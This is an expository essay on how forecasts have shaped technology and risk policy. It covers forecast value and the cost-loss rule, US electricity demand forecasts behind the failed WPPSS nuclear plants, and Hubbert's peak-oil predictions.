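# Historical cases of forecasts steering technology and risk policy

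## How a forecast changes a decision, and how to judge whether it helped

Governments and utilities often have to make decisions about technology and risk before they have the facts that would settle them. A power station takes years to build, so a utility orders it based on a forecast of demand. A health ministry that waits to see whether a new virus spreads may have no vaccine if it does. Since the mid-twentieth century, governments and utilities have acted on forecasts of electricity use, oil depletion, population, epidemics and climate, some of which proved badly wrong. Governments now receive forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way.

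Judging whether such a forecast helped is harder than judging whether it came true. Many of the methods for judging whether a forecast helped come from meteorology, where forecasters issue predictions daily and can check them the next morning.

### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely an event is. A projection is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held. A scenario is one coherent set of assumptions about the future, usually given without a probability. Emergency planners often work from a reasonable worst case, a severe but plausible scenario that is not a prediction.

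Climate scientists distinguish these terms carefully. *Climate projection*, a page from the European Commission's research centre (JRC), defines a climate projection as the simulated response of the climate to a scenario of future emissions. The projection rests on social and technological assumptions that may not come true. A counterfactual is what would have happened had the forecast or the decision been different. The glossary of the IPCC (2014), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes baseline scenarios, which assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or planned, as "counterfactual constructions".

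Decision-makers want a forecast and will treat whatever they receive as one. The *Introduction* to a set of papers on population forecasting explains that demographers make projections, which are by definition correct unless the arithmetic is wrong, and that users treat them as forecasts.

In 1972 the US Department of the Interior published *United States Energy Through the Year 2000*. Its analysts assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6 percent a year, the rate of the previous two decades, and projected primary energy use of 201 exajoules in 2000 (an exajoule is a million trillion joules). Actual use was 105. Berkeley Lab's *What can history teach us about forecasts of energy use?* (2002), a summary of a review by Paul Craig, Ashok Gadgil and Jonathan Koomey, classes the method as trend projection and scores the result as a forecast that was too high by almost a factor of two.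 Both descriptions are fair. The projection's arithmetic is correct, since about 75 exajoules growing at 3.6 percent a year does reach about 201 in twenty-eight years. The growth assumption was wrong, since the same figures imply actual growth of roughly 1.2 percent a year. But a planner who needs one number for 2000 has no place to record the assumption behind it, and the assumption is soon forgotten.

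Assumptions also matter more the further ahead a projection extends. Over five or ten years, a demographer can extrapolate from people already born and behavior already observed. Gilman argues in *The Future Has No Data* that beyond that range, the result depends increasingly on what the modeler expects, fears or hopes.

### Accuracy and value

The meteorologist Allan Murphy, in *What is a good forecast?* (1993), distinguished three ways in which a forecast can be good. Consistency is the match between the forecast and what the forecaster believes. Quality is the match between the forecast and what happens, and accuracy is its most familiar part. Value is the benefit people gain by using the forecast to make decisions. Murphy wrote that forecasts have "no intrinsic value", since all of their value comes through users' decisions. Palmer and Richardson's essay on weather forecasts, *Decisions,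 decisions…!* (2014), opens with his remark.

A forecast can easily be accurate but useless. *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group of meteorologists (JWGFVR), gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) describes a less obvious case. In 1884, J. P. Finley reported that more than 95 percent of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had proved correct. His count included the days when he forecast no tornado and none came. Because tornadoes are rare, forecasting "no tornado" every day would also have scored very well without warning anyone.

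An accurate forecast also has little value when nobody can act on it. Doswell and Brooks give the example of a farmer facing hail in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*. Warnings of severe storms generally come less than an hour ahead, too late to save a crop. The farmer can decide whether to buy hail insurance, but the useful information for that decision is how often hail falls in the district over the long term. Sometimes people could act on a forecast but don't. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz cites falling school attendance and rising numbers of pensioners as changes that forecasters predicted correctly and their audience disregarded.

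Inaccurate forecasts can be useful. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, yet it can still help a forecaster write a public bulletin. Doswell and Brooks imagine a weather service that is always wrong. An intelligent user would still benefit from it by preparing for the opposite of each forecast.

### The cost-loss rule

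Valuing a forecast requires a rule for turning its probability into a decision. The simplest is the cost-loss rule, under which a decision-maker acts when the probability of harm exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss that protection would prevent.

The derivation takes a few lines, and Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, set it out for an organizer wondering whether to cancel an outdoor event. Call the cost of protection C, the loss without protection L, and the probability of harm p. Protection costs C whatever happens. Going without costs nothing if the harm stays away and L if it comes, so on average it costs pL. Protection is therefore the cheaper course when pL > C, or

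p > C/L.

Suppose protection costs 10 and averts a loss of 100, so the threshold for acting is a 10 percent probability of loss. If forecasters revise the probability from 5 to 8 percent, a sensible decision-maker still does nothing, because the expected loss of 8 is less than the cost of protection. If they revise it from 8 to 15 percent, protection becomes the better choice and saves 5 on average. The revision from 5 to 8 may have been better science, but it is worth nothing to this user, though it would matter to a neighbor whose protection costs 6.

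A precaution can be sound even if the harm never arrives. With the same numbers, a 15 percent chance of harm means that no harm occurs on about 85 of 100 occasions, and each time somebody will complain of a false alarm. Yet protecting on all 100 occasions costs 1,000, while never protecting costs about 1,500. Likewise, the US government's 1976 decision to vaccinate against swine flu was not necessarily a mistake just because no pandemic followed.

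A made-up year of rain forecasts in the JWGFVR guide shows how much accuracy and value can differ. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is right on 82 of them. It also rains on 23 of the other 245 days, so the forecasts are correct 83 percent of the time. The table compares three users of these forecasts, who each lose 100 when rain catches them unprotected but pay different amounts for protection. It applies Palmer and Richardson's scale of value to the guide's figures. The scale runs from 0, for a user who knows only how often it rains in general, to 1, for a user with perfect forecasts.

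| Cost of protection per day | Yearly cost, following the forecast | Yearly cost, best fixed habit | Yearly cost, perfect oracle | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,900 | 1,825 (protect every day) | 525 | below 0 |
| 10 | 3,500 | 3,650 (protect every day) | 1,050 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 5,900 | 10,500 (never protect) | 3,150 | 0.63 |

The same forecasts, with the same accuracy score, greatly help the third user but are nearly worthless to the second, and the first would do better to ignore them. This is partly because a yes-or-no forecast hides the probability, which each user needs to compare with a different threshold. Palmer and Richardson found this pattern in real forecasts of rainfall over Europe in the summer of 2014. The single high-resolution forecast from the European weather centre ECMWF had no value for users with very low or very high ratios of cost to loss. ECMWF's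 ensemble, a set of forecasts from which users can read off a probability, had more value than the single forecast at every ratio.

All this describes a best case. *What is the true value of forecasts?* notes that models of this kind assume perfectly informed, hyperrational users and don't show what real users gain. The rule has further limits in public policy. A government may face a given decision only once, so an average over 100 occasions is of little use to it, and it often has only a rough idea of C and L. The rule also doesn't account for whether the people who bear C are the people who would suffer L.

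### Acting in stages

The rule as it stands allows one choice, now or never. Large precautions usually come in parts, and this changes the sums.

Suppose the protection that costs 10 has two stages. The first costs 2 and covers designs, permits and an option on a contract. The second costs 8 and covers construction. Unless the first stage is done now, there won't be time to finish. The probability of harm is currently 15 percent. Before the second stage has to begin, a better forecast will arrive, with a one-in-four chance of raising the probability to 54 percent and a three-in-four chance of lowering it to 2 percent. Weighted by their chances, these average 15 percent, as they should, because forecasters who expect to revise upward later should do so now.

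Doing everything at once costs 10. Under the staged plan, the decision-maker always pays the first 2. One time in four they also pay the remaining 8, which adds 2 on average. Three times in four they stop and accept a 2 percent chance of losing 100, which adds 1.5 on average. The expected cost is therefore 5.5, a little over half the cost of doing everything at once.

Staging can also make it worthwhile to start a precaution that isn't worth taking in full now. At a probability of 8 percent, full protection is not worth its cost of 10. But if the next forecast has a one in eight chance of showing 50 percent and will otherwise show 2 percent, the staged plan costs 4.75 on average, compared with 8 for doing nothing.

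Whether anyone can play for time like this depends on the lead time, the time between committing to an action and its taking effect. If the whole of the protection has to be under way before the better forecast comes, the choice is all or nothing again. Delay may also have a price. In the example that Jewson and colleagues work through, the organizer can cancel a Saturday event cheaply on Thursday, for C2, or dearly on Friday, for C1. Waiting until Friday costs on average

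p′C1 + (1 − p′)p̂L,

where p′ is the chance that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to make the organizer cancel, and p̂ is the chance of bad weather if it isn't. The organizer should cancel on Thursday only if C2 is smaller than this sum. With the odds used above for a 15 percent risk, an early cost of 10 and a late cost of 20, waiting costs 6.5 and wins. The late cost would have to pass 34 before early action became the better bargain. When Jewson and colleagues tried their method on real temperature forecasts, in a preprint that had not gone through peer review, it gave better decisions overall than simpler rules did, though at some settings the best of the simpler rules beat it.

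They apply the same reasoning to a town deciding whether to build a sea wall now or wait for better projections of sea level. They note that the town may be able to build a wall now and raise it later, though probably at a higher total cost. Millner and Heyen (2017) add that the value of a forecasting system comes from its whole series of updates, minus what users pay each time they change their plans. A staged policy works best with a trigger, an observation named in advance that starts, stops or changes it. Without one, officials can put off the second stage indefinitely, or go ahead with it because they have already paid for the first.

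### Forecasts that alter what they predict

The cost-loss rule assumes that protection reduces the damage without affecting the event itself, as an umbrella keeps someone dry without stopping the rain. In public policy, that assumption is often false.

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton observed that a public prediction about society becomes part of the situation and can change the course of events. A forecast is self-defeating when it prompts action that stops it from coming true. Merton's example was Marx's prediction of growing misery among workers, which encouraged workers to organize and so helped to prevent the misery. His 1948 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* describes the reverse, in which depositors hear a false rumor that a sound bank is about to fail, they all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

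Checking whether a forecast came true is misleading when the forecast itself affected the outcome. A self-defeating forecast looks like a mistake even though it may have been extremely valuable, and a self-fulfilling one looks like foresight. Judging either requires an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast, which nobody can observe. This is one reason people still argue over the COVID-19 projections of March 2020. It also allows any forecaster whose predicted catastrophe didn't happen to claim that the warning prevented it. That claim deserves belief only with evidence that people acted because of the forecast, and that their actions were early and large enough to make the difference.

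Forecasters may also have less reason to do their work well when a policy-maker's actions affect the outcome. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2023) models a forecaster in this position and concludes that, under plausible conditions, the forecaster acquires less private information when the policy-maker intervenes more strongly.

### Assumption drag

The case for waiting depended on a second forecast that would take in new evidence, but forecasters do not always supply one. In *Forecasting: An Appraisal for Policy-Makers and Planners* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher used the term "assumption drag" for when forecasters keep relying on core assumptions after evidence has made them outdated.

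After the 1973 oil embargo, higher prices led American industries and households to use energy more efficiently, and energy use stopped tracking economic growth. Many forecasters still assumed the two would rise together. In 1979 the US Department of Energy compiled dozens of forecasts of energy use in 2000. They varied enormously, and actual use was at the very bottom of their range. Gadgil's explanation, according to Berkeley Lab, is that extrapolating a trend discourages forecasters from looking for its cause, so they can't tell when that cause has changed. He and his co-authors see the same weakness in more elaborate statistical models.

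Assumption drag takes away the benefit of acting in stages. If the second forecast in the example above merely repeats 15 percent, the decision-maker pays 2 and then 8, and saves nothing by waiting.

### Four questions, and a warning about precedents

Four questions make it possible to compare cases as different as a power station and a lockdown.

Judging whether a forecast helped requires knowing what it predicted, what decision it changed, how reversible that decision was, and who was harmed by its errors. An account of the prediction should include its assumptions and any probability, because critics and defenders of a famous number tend to drop both. If officials had already settled on a policy and used the forecast to support it, a better forecast would have made no difference. Reversibility varies: a utility can let a contract option lapse at small cost, but it cannot recover the money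 spent on a half-built plant. Even a policy with a good average result can badly hurt people who had no say in it, and the forecasters are seldom among those hurt.

Well-known cases are a poor sample of forecasts in general. Spectacular failures make good stories, but when a sound precaution works, there is no disaster to write about. Suppose that 50 forecasts in 1,000 fail badly, and that writers remember all 50 failures but only 50 of the others. Half of the remembered cases are then failures, ten times the true rate. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, Keyfitz (1982) describes a more reliable approach. He had assembled 1,000 population forecasts and compared each with the later outcome, and he still found ample room for improvement. Individual histories are good evidence of how a forecast goes wrong and how the error affects a decision, but finding out how often that happens requires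 counting the unremarkable cases too.

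## Electricity demand forecasts and the power plants built on them, 1965–1985

American utilities have published a pooled ten-year forecast of electricity demand every year since 1974, so readers can examine the whole series rather than only its most notorious forecasts. For the first decade, the forecasts were too high. Utilities had already ordered power plants based on similar forecasts. In the Pacific Northwest, they started building five nuclear reactors and finished only one, and the project led to what was then the largest municipal bond default in US history.

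### Seven percent a year

In the decades before 1973, American electricity use grew by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. Each generation of power plants was larger and cheaper to run than the last, the real price of power fell, and customers bought more of it. Planners assumed this growth would continue. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, describe how the energy analyst Chauncey Starr took the share of the nation's energy used to generate electricity, which had been rising by 2.6 percent a year, and extended the trend to about 50 percent in 2000. His chart included no economic factors, and the actual share was 33 percent. The Atomic Energy Commission had made a similar projection of electricity demand in 1962, in a report designed to promote nuclear plants.

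Over 15 years, growth of 7 percent a year multiplies demand by 2.76, while growth of 2 percent multiplies it by 1.35. A utility whose customers now use 1,000 megawatts would need about 1,760 megawatts of new supply at 7 percent growth and 350 at 2 percent. If it plans for 7 percent and demand grows at 2 percent, its forecast of total demand will be about twice the actual figure, and it will build about five times as much new supply as it needs.

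Utilities had to plan far ahead because a large coal or nuclear plant took around a decade to license and build, and often longer. The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), the agency responsible for the Northwest's five reactors, signed contracts for one of them in January 1971 and finished it in 1984, so whether the plant was needed depended on demand in the 1980s.

Utilities also had some reason to err on the high side. A shortage meant blackouts and public blame, while a surplus meant somewhat higher bills for everyone. Under the cost-loss rule, building for demand that probably won't arrive can make sense if a shortage would do enough damage. That justifies adding a safety margin to the construction plan, but not raising the forecast as well, which would count the risk of a shortage twice.

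### The NERC fan

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, gathered the utilities' forecasts into a national summary each year. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a 1994 brief from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), gives the growth rates. The last column below shows the growth each rate would produce over ten years.

| Year of forecast | Expected growth, percent a year | Total growth over ten years |
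|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7 | 74% |
| 1979 | 4.7 | 58% |
| 1981 | 3.4 | 40% |
| 1983 | 2.8 | 32% |
| 1985 | 2.2 | 24% |
| 1989 | 1.9 | 21% |
| 1992 | 2.0 | 22% |

On a chart, each year's forecast starts a little later and climbs less steeply than the one before. The lines spread out like a fan, which is why they are called the "NERC fan".

Utilities cut their forecast growth rate eight times in a row between 1977 and 1985. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should revise upward about as often as downward, which would make eight straight cuts a 1 in 256 chance. Bad luck may explain some of the cuts, since a recession and a second oil shock came during those years. But the pattern looks like assumption drag, with utilities giving up the old trend only gradually. Some forecasters in the late 1970s expected demand to grow about 6 percent a year through the 1980s, but it grew about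 half as fast. By the end of the decade, according to NREL, demand was exceeding the forecasts, and utilities raised them slightly.

Nelson and Peck (1985), in *The NERC Fan*, examined the forecasts in retrospect. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, asked whether the forecasters should have done better. They compared NERC's projections with benchmark forecasts from simple, well-established models, which is a fair test. If a simple model using the data of the time makes the same mistake, the slowdown was mostly a surprise, but if it does better, the forecasters neglected something they could have known.

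A related report, *NERC summary load forecasts*, from the consultancy National Economic Research Associates and the University of Washington, tentatively explains the errors in the forecasts of 1974 to 1983. The economy slowed unexpectedly, and utilities either did not expect high electricity prices to last or underestimated how far customers would cut back in response. Better price data would not correct an underestimate of customers' response, because that error lies in the forecasting model rather than its inputs.

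Forecasts of total energy use for the year 2000 suggest that bad models caused much of the error. In 1979 the economists Hudson and Jorgensen assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000, but they forecast energy use of 168 exajoules, more than 60 percent too high. (Craig and colleagues give actual use as 103 exajoules in some places and 105 in others.) Later analysts could get the right answer from 1980 models of this type only by using prices several times higher than the real ones. The models could not represent new technology that appeared because energy had become expensive.

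More elaborate statistics did not help much either. Craig and colleagues cite a study by Huss of utility forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric methods failed to beat extrapolation and judgment in any sector. Asking what people used electricity for did help in at least one case. By the late 1970s, nearly every household in California's Sacramento Valley had an air conditioner. The California Energy Commission reasoned that few homes were left to buy one and correctly concluded that demand growth would slow. The state then wrote this kind of analysis into law, along with efficiency rules that slowed demand further, so the forecast contributed a little to the slowdown it predicted.

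A utility manager in 1976 would have had trouble telling which forecasts were good, though. That year Amory Lovins, an advocate of energy efficiency, published a scenario that predicted total energy use in 2000 almost exactly. But he expected energy use to be falling by then, when it was rising, and renewables to supply far more than they did. When researchers surveyed nearly 200 energy experts about a dozen well-known studies, those who favored growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's work the lowest possible grade for analytical quality, while those who favored conservation gave it an A minus. The two groups nearly agreed on its influence, which the first graded A and the second A minus.

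### How the Northwest came to order five reactors

Dams on the Columbia River gave the Pacific Northwest the cheapest electricity in the country. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold power from the federal dams to local utilities and large industrial customers such as aluminum smelters. By the 1960s good dam sites were running out. According to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, Bonneville and the region's utilities forecast in the late 1960s that demand would triple between 1970 and 1990, which implies growth of 5.6 percent a year. In 1968 they announced a program of 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and more dams.

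The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) was a joint agency of public utilities with little experience building power plants. Congress later set up a planning body, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, to prevent a repeat of the WPPSS affair. The Council traces the affair to May 1965, when Owen Hurd, the managing director of WPPSS, declared nuclear power the region's resource of the future.

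Bonneville could not legally build power plants, so it paid for them through "net billing". A utility bought a share of a WPPSS reactor, and Bonneville deducted the cost of that share from the utility's power bill. If a utility's power bill was $20,000 a month and its share of a reactor cost $15,000 a month, it paid Bonneville only $5,000. Bonneville recovered the deducted amount from all its customers through its rates, whether or not the reactor ever ran. Plants 1, 2 and 3 went ahead on these terms.

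Bonneville did not back the debt for Plants 4 and 5. New tax rules in 1972 ended net billing for later projects, and in 1975 a federal court ordered Bonneville to prepare an environmental impact statement, which took until 1980. Rather than wait for Bonneville's backing, 88 public utilities agreed in July 1976 to pay for the two plants themselves on "take-or-pay" terms, which meant they would owe the money even if WPPSS never finished the plants.

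They signed because the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee, the utilities' planning group, forecast a shortage. The SEC (1988), the federal securities regulator, found that the committee simply added up the forecasts each utility sent in, checking only for arithmetic errors. Many small utilities had no written guidance except a 1965 Bonneville manual. Some ignored the effect of price on demand. When a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility might count the factory in its own total. An article in Financial History (2022) faults the committee for doing no rigorous econometric modeling, though Huss's results suggest that modeling alone might not have fixed the forecasts.

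Bonneville prepared the forecasts for many small utilities. The committee included these in its total and sent the total to Bonneville, which cited the coming shortage when it urged utilities to build plants. The apparent agreement among forecasters was partly the result of Bonneville having prepared many of the forecasts.

The SEC's staff compared successive forecasts with actual use. The figures for 1981–82 are in average megawatts. An average megawatt is one megawatt supplied continuously through the year.

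| Year of forecast | Forecast demand for 1981–82 | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 19,199 | 4,094 |
| 1975 | 18,492 | 3,387 |
| 1976 | 18,234 | 3,129 |
| 1977 | 17,789 | 2,684 |
| 1978 | 17,555 | 2,450 |
| 1979 | 17,298 | 2,193 |
| 1980 | 16,993 | 1,888 |
| 1981 | 16,105 | 1,000 |
| Actual use | 15,105 | |

WPPSS expected plants 4 and 5 to supply about 1,700 average megawatts together. The forecast made in 1976, the year the utilities signed, was too high by nearly twice that amount.

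The predicted shortage also depended on planners counting only the hydropower available in the worst drought the region had recorded in about 40 years. With average water, the dams could supply another 1,500 to 2,500 average megawatts, roughly as much as the two reactors. Planning for drought is sensible in a region that depends on rivers, but the documents that WPPSS gave to bond buyers presented the drought-year deficit in tables and charts and described ordinary years in one sentence without figures. Investors could easily mistake the worst case for a forecast.

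Bonneville pressed the utilities to sign up for plants 4 and 5. Its administrator, Donald Hodel, told them in November 1974 that any utility needing new power in the mid-1980s should join immediately. On June 24, 1976, he gave formal notice that Bonneville might be unable to meet growth in their demand. "Bonneville was the Godfather," one utility official said afterward. Around the time of the notice, an engineering firm that Bonneville had hired reported that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating the same amount with nuclear power. Bonneville held the report until October, after the utilities had signed, and then attacked it.

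### Seattle's refusal

Seattle's municipal utility, City Light, was expected to take a 10 percent share of plants 4 and 5. An environmental group sued to force a review, then agreed to drop the suit if the city commissioned an independent study of its future demand. *Energy 1990*, published in January 1976, predicted that customers would use less electricity as it grew more expensive and estimated that conservation could meet much of the city's future need. The regional forecasters had assumed that power was so cheap that customers would not notice a small price increase. In July, after contentious hearings, the city council voted not to take a share in the plants.

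Seattle's decision is the closest thing to a counterfactual in this case. The city faced the same regional warnings as the 88 utilities that signed, but it had a different forecast and did not sign. The comparison is imperfect because Seattle also had an organized opposition and could see costs rising at the reactors already under construction. The other utilities could also have read *Energy 1990*, which had been public for six months when they signed.

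A modest correction to the regional forecast would probably not have stopped plants 4 and 5. At about this time the utilities' committee lowered its own forecast of growth from 4.9 to 3.9 percent a year. For a region using 14,000 average megawatts, that change lowers projected demand ten years later by about 2,000 average megawatts, more than the two plants would have produced. But the program continued. The lower forecast still showed a shortage, and the committee could always point to delays at some other plant. To change the decision, a forecast had to show no shortage, as Seattle's did, and reach people willing to act on it.

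### The default

One month after the utilities signed, WPPSS added $540 million to its cost estimate for the two plants. The SEC's *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988) recounts that the estimate eventually rose from the original $2.25 billion to almost $12 billion. Engineers designed the plants while crews were building them, so changes meant tearing out finished work. Managers kept their budgets "tight but attainable", hoping to hold costs down. By their own risk analysis, the budget they adopted in 1980 had only a 20 percent chance of being met. That November, their staff estimated that the five plants would cost $4.4 billion more than budgeted, but management rejected the estimate and announced an increase of $1.4 billion.

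The utilities owed nothing until the plants ran or until 1988, whichever came first, so WPPSS borrowed to cover the interest as well as the construction. It sold bonds for plants 4 and 5 fourteen times between February 1977 and March 1981 and raised $2.25 billion, which was the original estimate of the entire cost. By then, plant 4 was 16 percent complete and plant 5 was 11 percent. The amount still to be raised had grown from $3.2 billion to $5.6 billion, and a new budget in May 1981 raised it to $8.9 billion.

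For each bond sale, WPPSS put the latest demand forecast into its offering document but left out that the forecasts kept falling and that demand kept coming in below them. By March 16, 1981, the committee's staff had drawn up tables showing a steep new cut in the forecast. The next day, WPPSS issued the offering document for its last sale, another $200 million of bonds, using the 1980 forecast. The SEC found no record that WPPSS or its consulting engineers had the new figures, but concluded that the engineers could have obtained them.

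WPPSS halted work on the two plants in 1981 and abandoned them in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that public utilities in the state had never had the legal authority to sign the take-or-pay contracts. WPPSS defaulted on the $2.25 billion in bonds that summer. Many small investors lost money, because investment trusts sold mainly to individuals had bought about a quarter of the bonds.

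The net-billed plants cost more in the end. Bonneville and WPPSS suspended construction of plant 1 at 65 percent completion and plant 3 at 76 percent. Only plant 2 entered service, and it cost $3.2 billion instead of the planned $465 million. The courts upheld the net-billing contracts, so Bonneville's customers paid. Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold between late 1979 and late 1983.

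### How much of the loss came from the forecast

The demand forecast explains why the utilities began plants 4 and 5. Robert McKinney, who managed one of the utilities, said that it joined only "to avert a regional power shortage". Financial History suggests that a more careful forecast might have made the plants unnecessary. Some public utilities also wanted large plants of their own, and some feared losing customers to private companies. But WPPSS probably could not have sold $2.25 billion of bonds for plants that nobody expected to need.

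A rough calculation suggests that rising costs, more than the error in the demand forecast, made the two WPPSS plants impossible to finish. In October 1981 Bonneville informally thought the region would not need the plants until the 1990s. If WPPSS had built them for the original $2.25 billion, having them ten years early would have cost about $225 million a year at 10 percent interest. That comes to $2.25 billion before compounding, less whatever the surplus power sold for. If the forecast had been right but costs had risen as they did, the region would have paid about $9.5 billion more than planned. The cost overrun was therefore potentially about four times as expensive as the forecast error. The amount actually borrowed for the two plants stayed at $2.25 billion because lenders stopped lending before the overrun could be financed.

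High interest rates added to the cost, but less than the delays did. When WPPSS's budget staff tested the 1981 estimate, they found that a fall in rates would not reduce it significantly. Most of the increase in interest costs came from longer construction schedules.

Price feedback also contributed. Forecasts of high demand led to expensive plants, the plants pushed up rates, and higher rates discouraged demand, so the forecasts were to some degree self-defeating. This can explain only part of the shortfall, because Bonneville's steep rate increases began in December 1979, and use in 1978–79 was already about 1,750 average megawatts below the 1974 forecast. Bonneville had raised its rates twice before, in 1965 and 1974, but its power was still far cheaper than the national average. The feedback better explains the next few years, when use hardly grew, though recession was also partly responsible.

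Regulation gave private utilities elsewhere a further reason to build. State and federal regulators set prices that allowed a utility to earn a return on its "rate base", the capital it had invested. At a return of 10 percent, a $1 billion plant earns its owners $100 million a year, while a conservation program that makes the plant unnecessary may earn them nothing. Some companies also wanted to include unfinished plants in the rate base, so that customers would start paying before the plants ran. The Congressional Research Service (1984) outlined a proposal to make such companies first prove that they had tried every cheaper alternative. Legislators evidently suspected that some had not, but the debate in Congress does not show how much the incentive affected what utilities built. The incentive was limited, because a utility that built too much could also lose a lot of money.

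WPPSS had no shareholders and earned no such return, but its members' contracts had a comparable effect. They postponed all payment until 1988, so the member utilities had little reason to question a forecast in 1976.

Because of the court's ruling, bondholders bore the loss on plants 4 and 5 instead of the utilities' customers. Demand had little to do with that. The utilities' lawyers could have sought a test case before anyone signed, as sponsors of earlier projects had.

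The forecasting error also cost more than it had to because nobody had arranged a way to stop the projects. In December 1979 Bonneville's own analysts reported that its forecasts for small utilities were consistently too high. Bonneville did not adjust them until early 1981, when it cut them by 6.88 percent, and in the meantime WPPSS borrowed about $890 million for plants 4 and 5. If the contracts had required a pause after, say, three successive cuts to the forecast, the utilities could have stopped before borrowing half of the $2.25 billion.

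### Planning for a range

Congress began to fix the region's power planning before the default, with the Northwest Power Act of 1980. The act let Bonneville buy the output of new plants, as it had wanted, but Bonneville first had to satisfy a new regional council that it had acquired cheaper resources, particularly conservation. The act ranked nuclear and conventional coal plants last. It also transferred forecasting from the people who wanted to build plants to the Northwest Power Planning Council (1983), as the new body was then called, which had to decide how much electricity the region would need and find the cheapest way to supply it. The council warned residents that new supplies, including conservation, would cost 6 to 15 times as much as power from the existing dams.

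The council planned for a range of demand instead of a single forecast. A region that uses 15,000 average megawatts will need about 1,600 more in ten years if demand grows by 1 percent a year, and about 7,200 more if it grows by 4 percent. The region can safely acquire the first 1,600. For the rest, it can buy options (sites, designs and licenses) and, as in the staged plan of the previous section, start construction only if demand grows at the higher rate.

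An option to build a plant helps only as much as it shortens the lead time. If a reactor takes three years to license and seven to build, a utility that already holds a license must still forecast demand seven years ahead. The method therefore favors conservation, which a utility can add in small amounts, and plants that can be built quickly. NREL pointed to gas turbines, wind and solar power for the same reason.

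Meanwhile, Bonneville was holding much more expensive options. It kept plants 1 and 3 in mothballs so that they could be completed if demand recovered, then gave up on both in 1994. Most of the construction money had been spent before Bonneville knew whether it wanted the plants, and in 2020 it was still paying $87 million a year on their debt.

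## Oil depletion forecasts and energy security policy, from 1956 to the shale boom

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, predicted in 1956 that US oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970, and it peaked in 1970. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter told the country that its oil and gas were running out. Over the next three decades the US government subsidized synthetic fuel, required refiners to use ethanol and committed itself to defending the Persian Gulf. Critics have blamed much of this policy on false forecasts of scarcity, and the United States now produces over a third more oil than it did in 1970.

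### Hubbert's curve

Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, started from two facts about any resource of fixed size. Production begins at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of yearly production equals the total amount ever produced, which can't exceed the amount recoverable at the start.

Infinitely many curves meet these conditions. Hubbert drew a single bell by hand. According to Deming (2023), in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*, he adopted a formula, the logistic equation, only later. If Q is the oil produced so far and U is the total that will ever be produced, the yearly production rate P is

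P = rQ(1 − Q/U),

where r sets how fast production grows at first. P is largest when Q is half of U, so production peaks when half the oil is gone.

The forecast therefore depends on U. For the United States, Hubbert started with an estimate of 110 billion barrels on land, raised it to 130 billion because recovery methods had improved, and added 20 billion offshore, for a U of 150 billion. American companies had produced about 53 billion barrels by the end of 1955 and were producing 2.42 billion a year. They had 22 billion barrels left to produce before reaching the halfway point of 75 billion. At an average of 2.6 billion barrels a year, that would take eight and a half years, until around 1964. Hubbert drew the peak at about 1965.

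Hubbert also tried a total of 200 billion barrels, which Deming thinks he considered an outer limit. The extra 50 billion, equal to eight East Texas fields, moves the halfway point by only 25 billion barrels. At 3 billion barrels a year, that delays the peak by about eight years. Hubbert put the later peak at about 1970, while AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's Curve Piqued Interest* dates the peak on the same graph to the early 1970s. Either way, a third more oil delays the peak by less than a decade, so Hubbert could be confident about the date while admitting he was unsure of the total.

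Hubbert assumed a world total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil. The Crash Watcher blog post *Refining Peak Oil Rosy Scenario Part 2* (2010) gives his predicted peak as 2000. According to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*, he later raised the total to about 2,000 billion barrels but predicted an earlier peak, in about 1995, because he expected production to climb much higher first. The table compares his forecasts with the production figures Deming gives.

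| Forecast | Total oil assumed (billion barrels) | Predicted peak | Actual production |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, lower case | 150 | about 1965 | Still rising in 1965; total produced by 2021 was 239 billion |
| United States, higher case | 200 | about 1970 | 3.5 billion in 1970, 1.8 billion in 2008, 4.5 billion in 2019 |
| World, 1956 | 1,250 | about 2000 | 21.7 billion in 1977, 34 billion in 2018 |
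| World, later version | about 2,000 | about 1995, at 40 billion a year | Still below 40 billion in 2018 |

U.S. production has since risen further, to about 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024, or 4.8 billion barrels for the year. World production that year was roughly 35 billion barrels.

### Why the peak looked like proof

After 1970, American oil production declined for 38 years. In a tribute after Hubbert's death, the National Academy of Sciences called his theory a "mathematical proof".

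The 1970 peak was weaker evidence than it seemed. Hubbert had offered two dates, and the one based on his own best estimate of the resource was wrong. Production can also fall while plenty of the resource remains. Deming cites the geologist Peter McCabe's example of Pennsylvania anthracite, a hard coal whose production followed an almost perfect bell curve and declined because demand fell.

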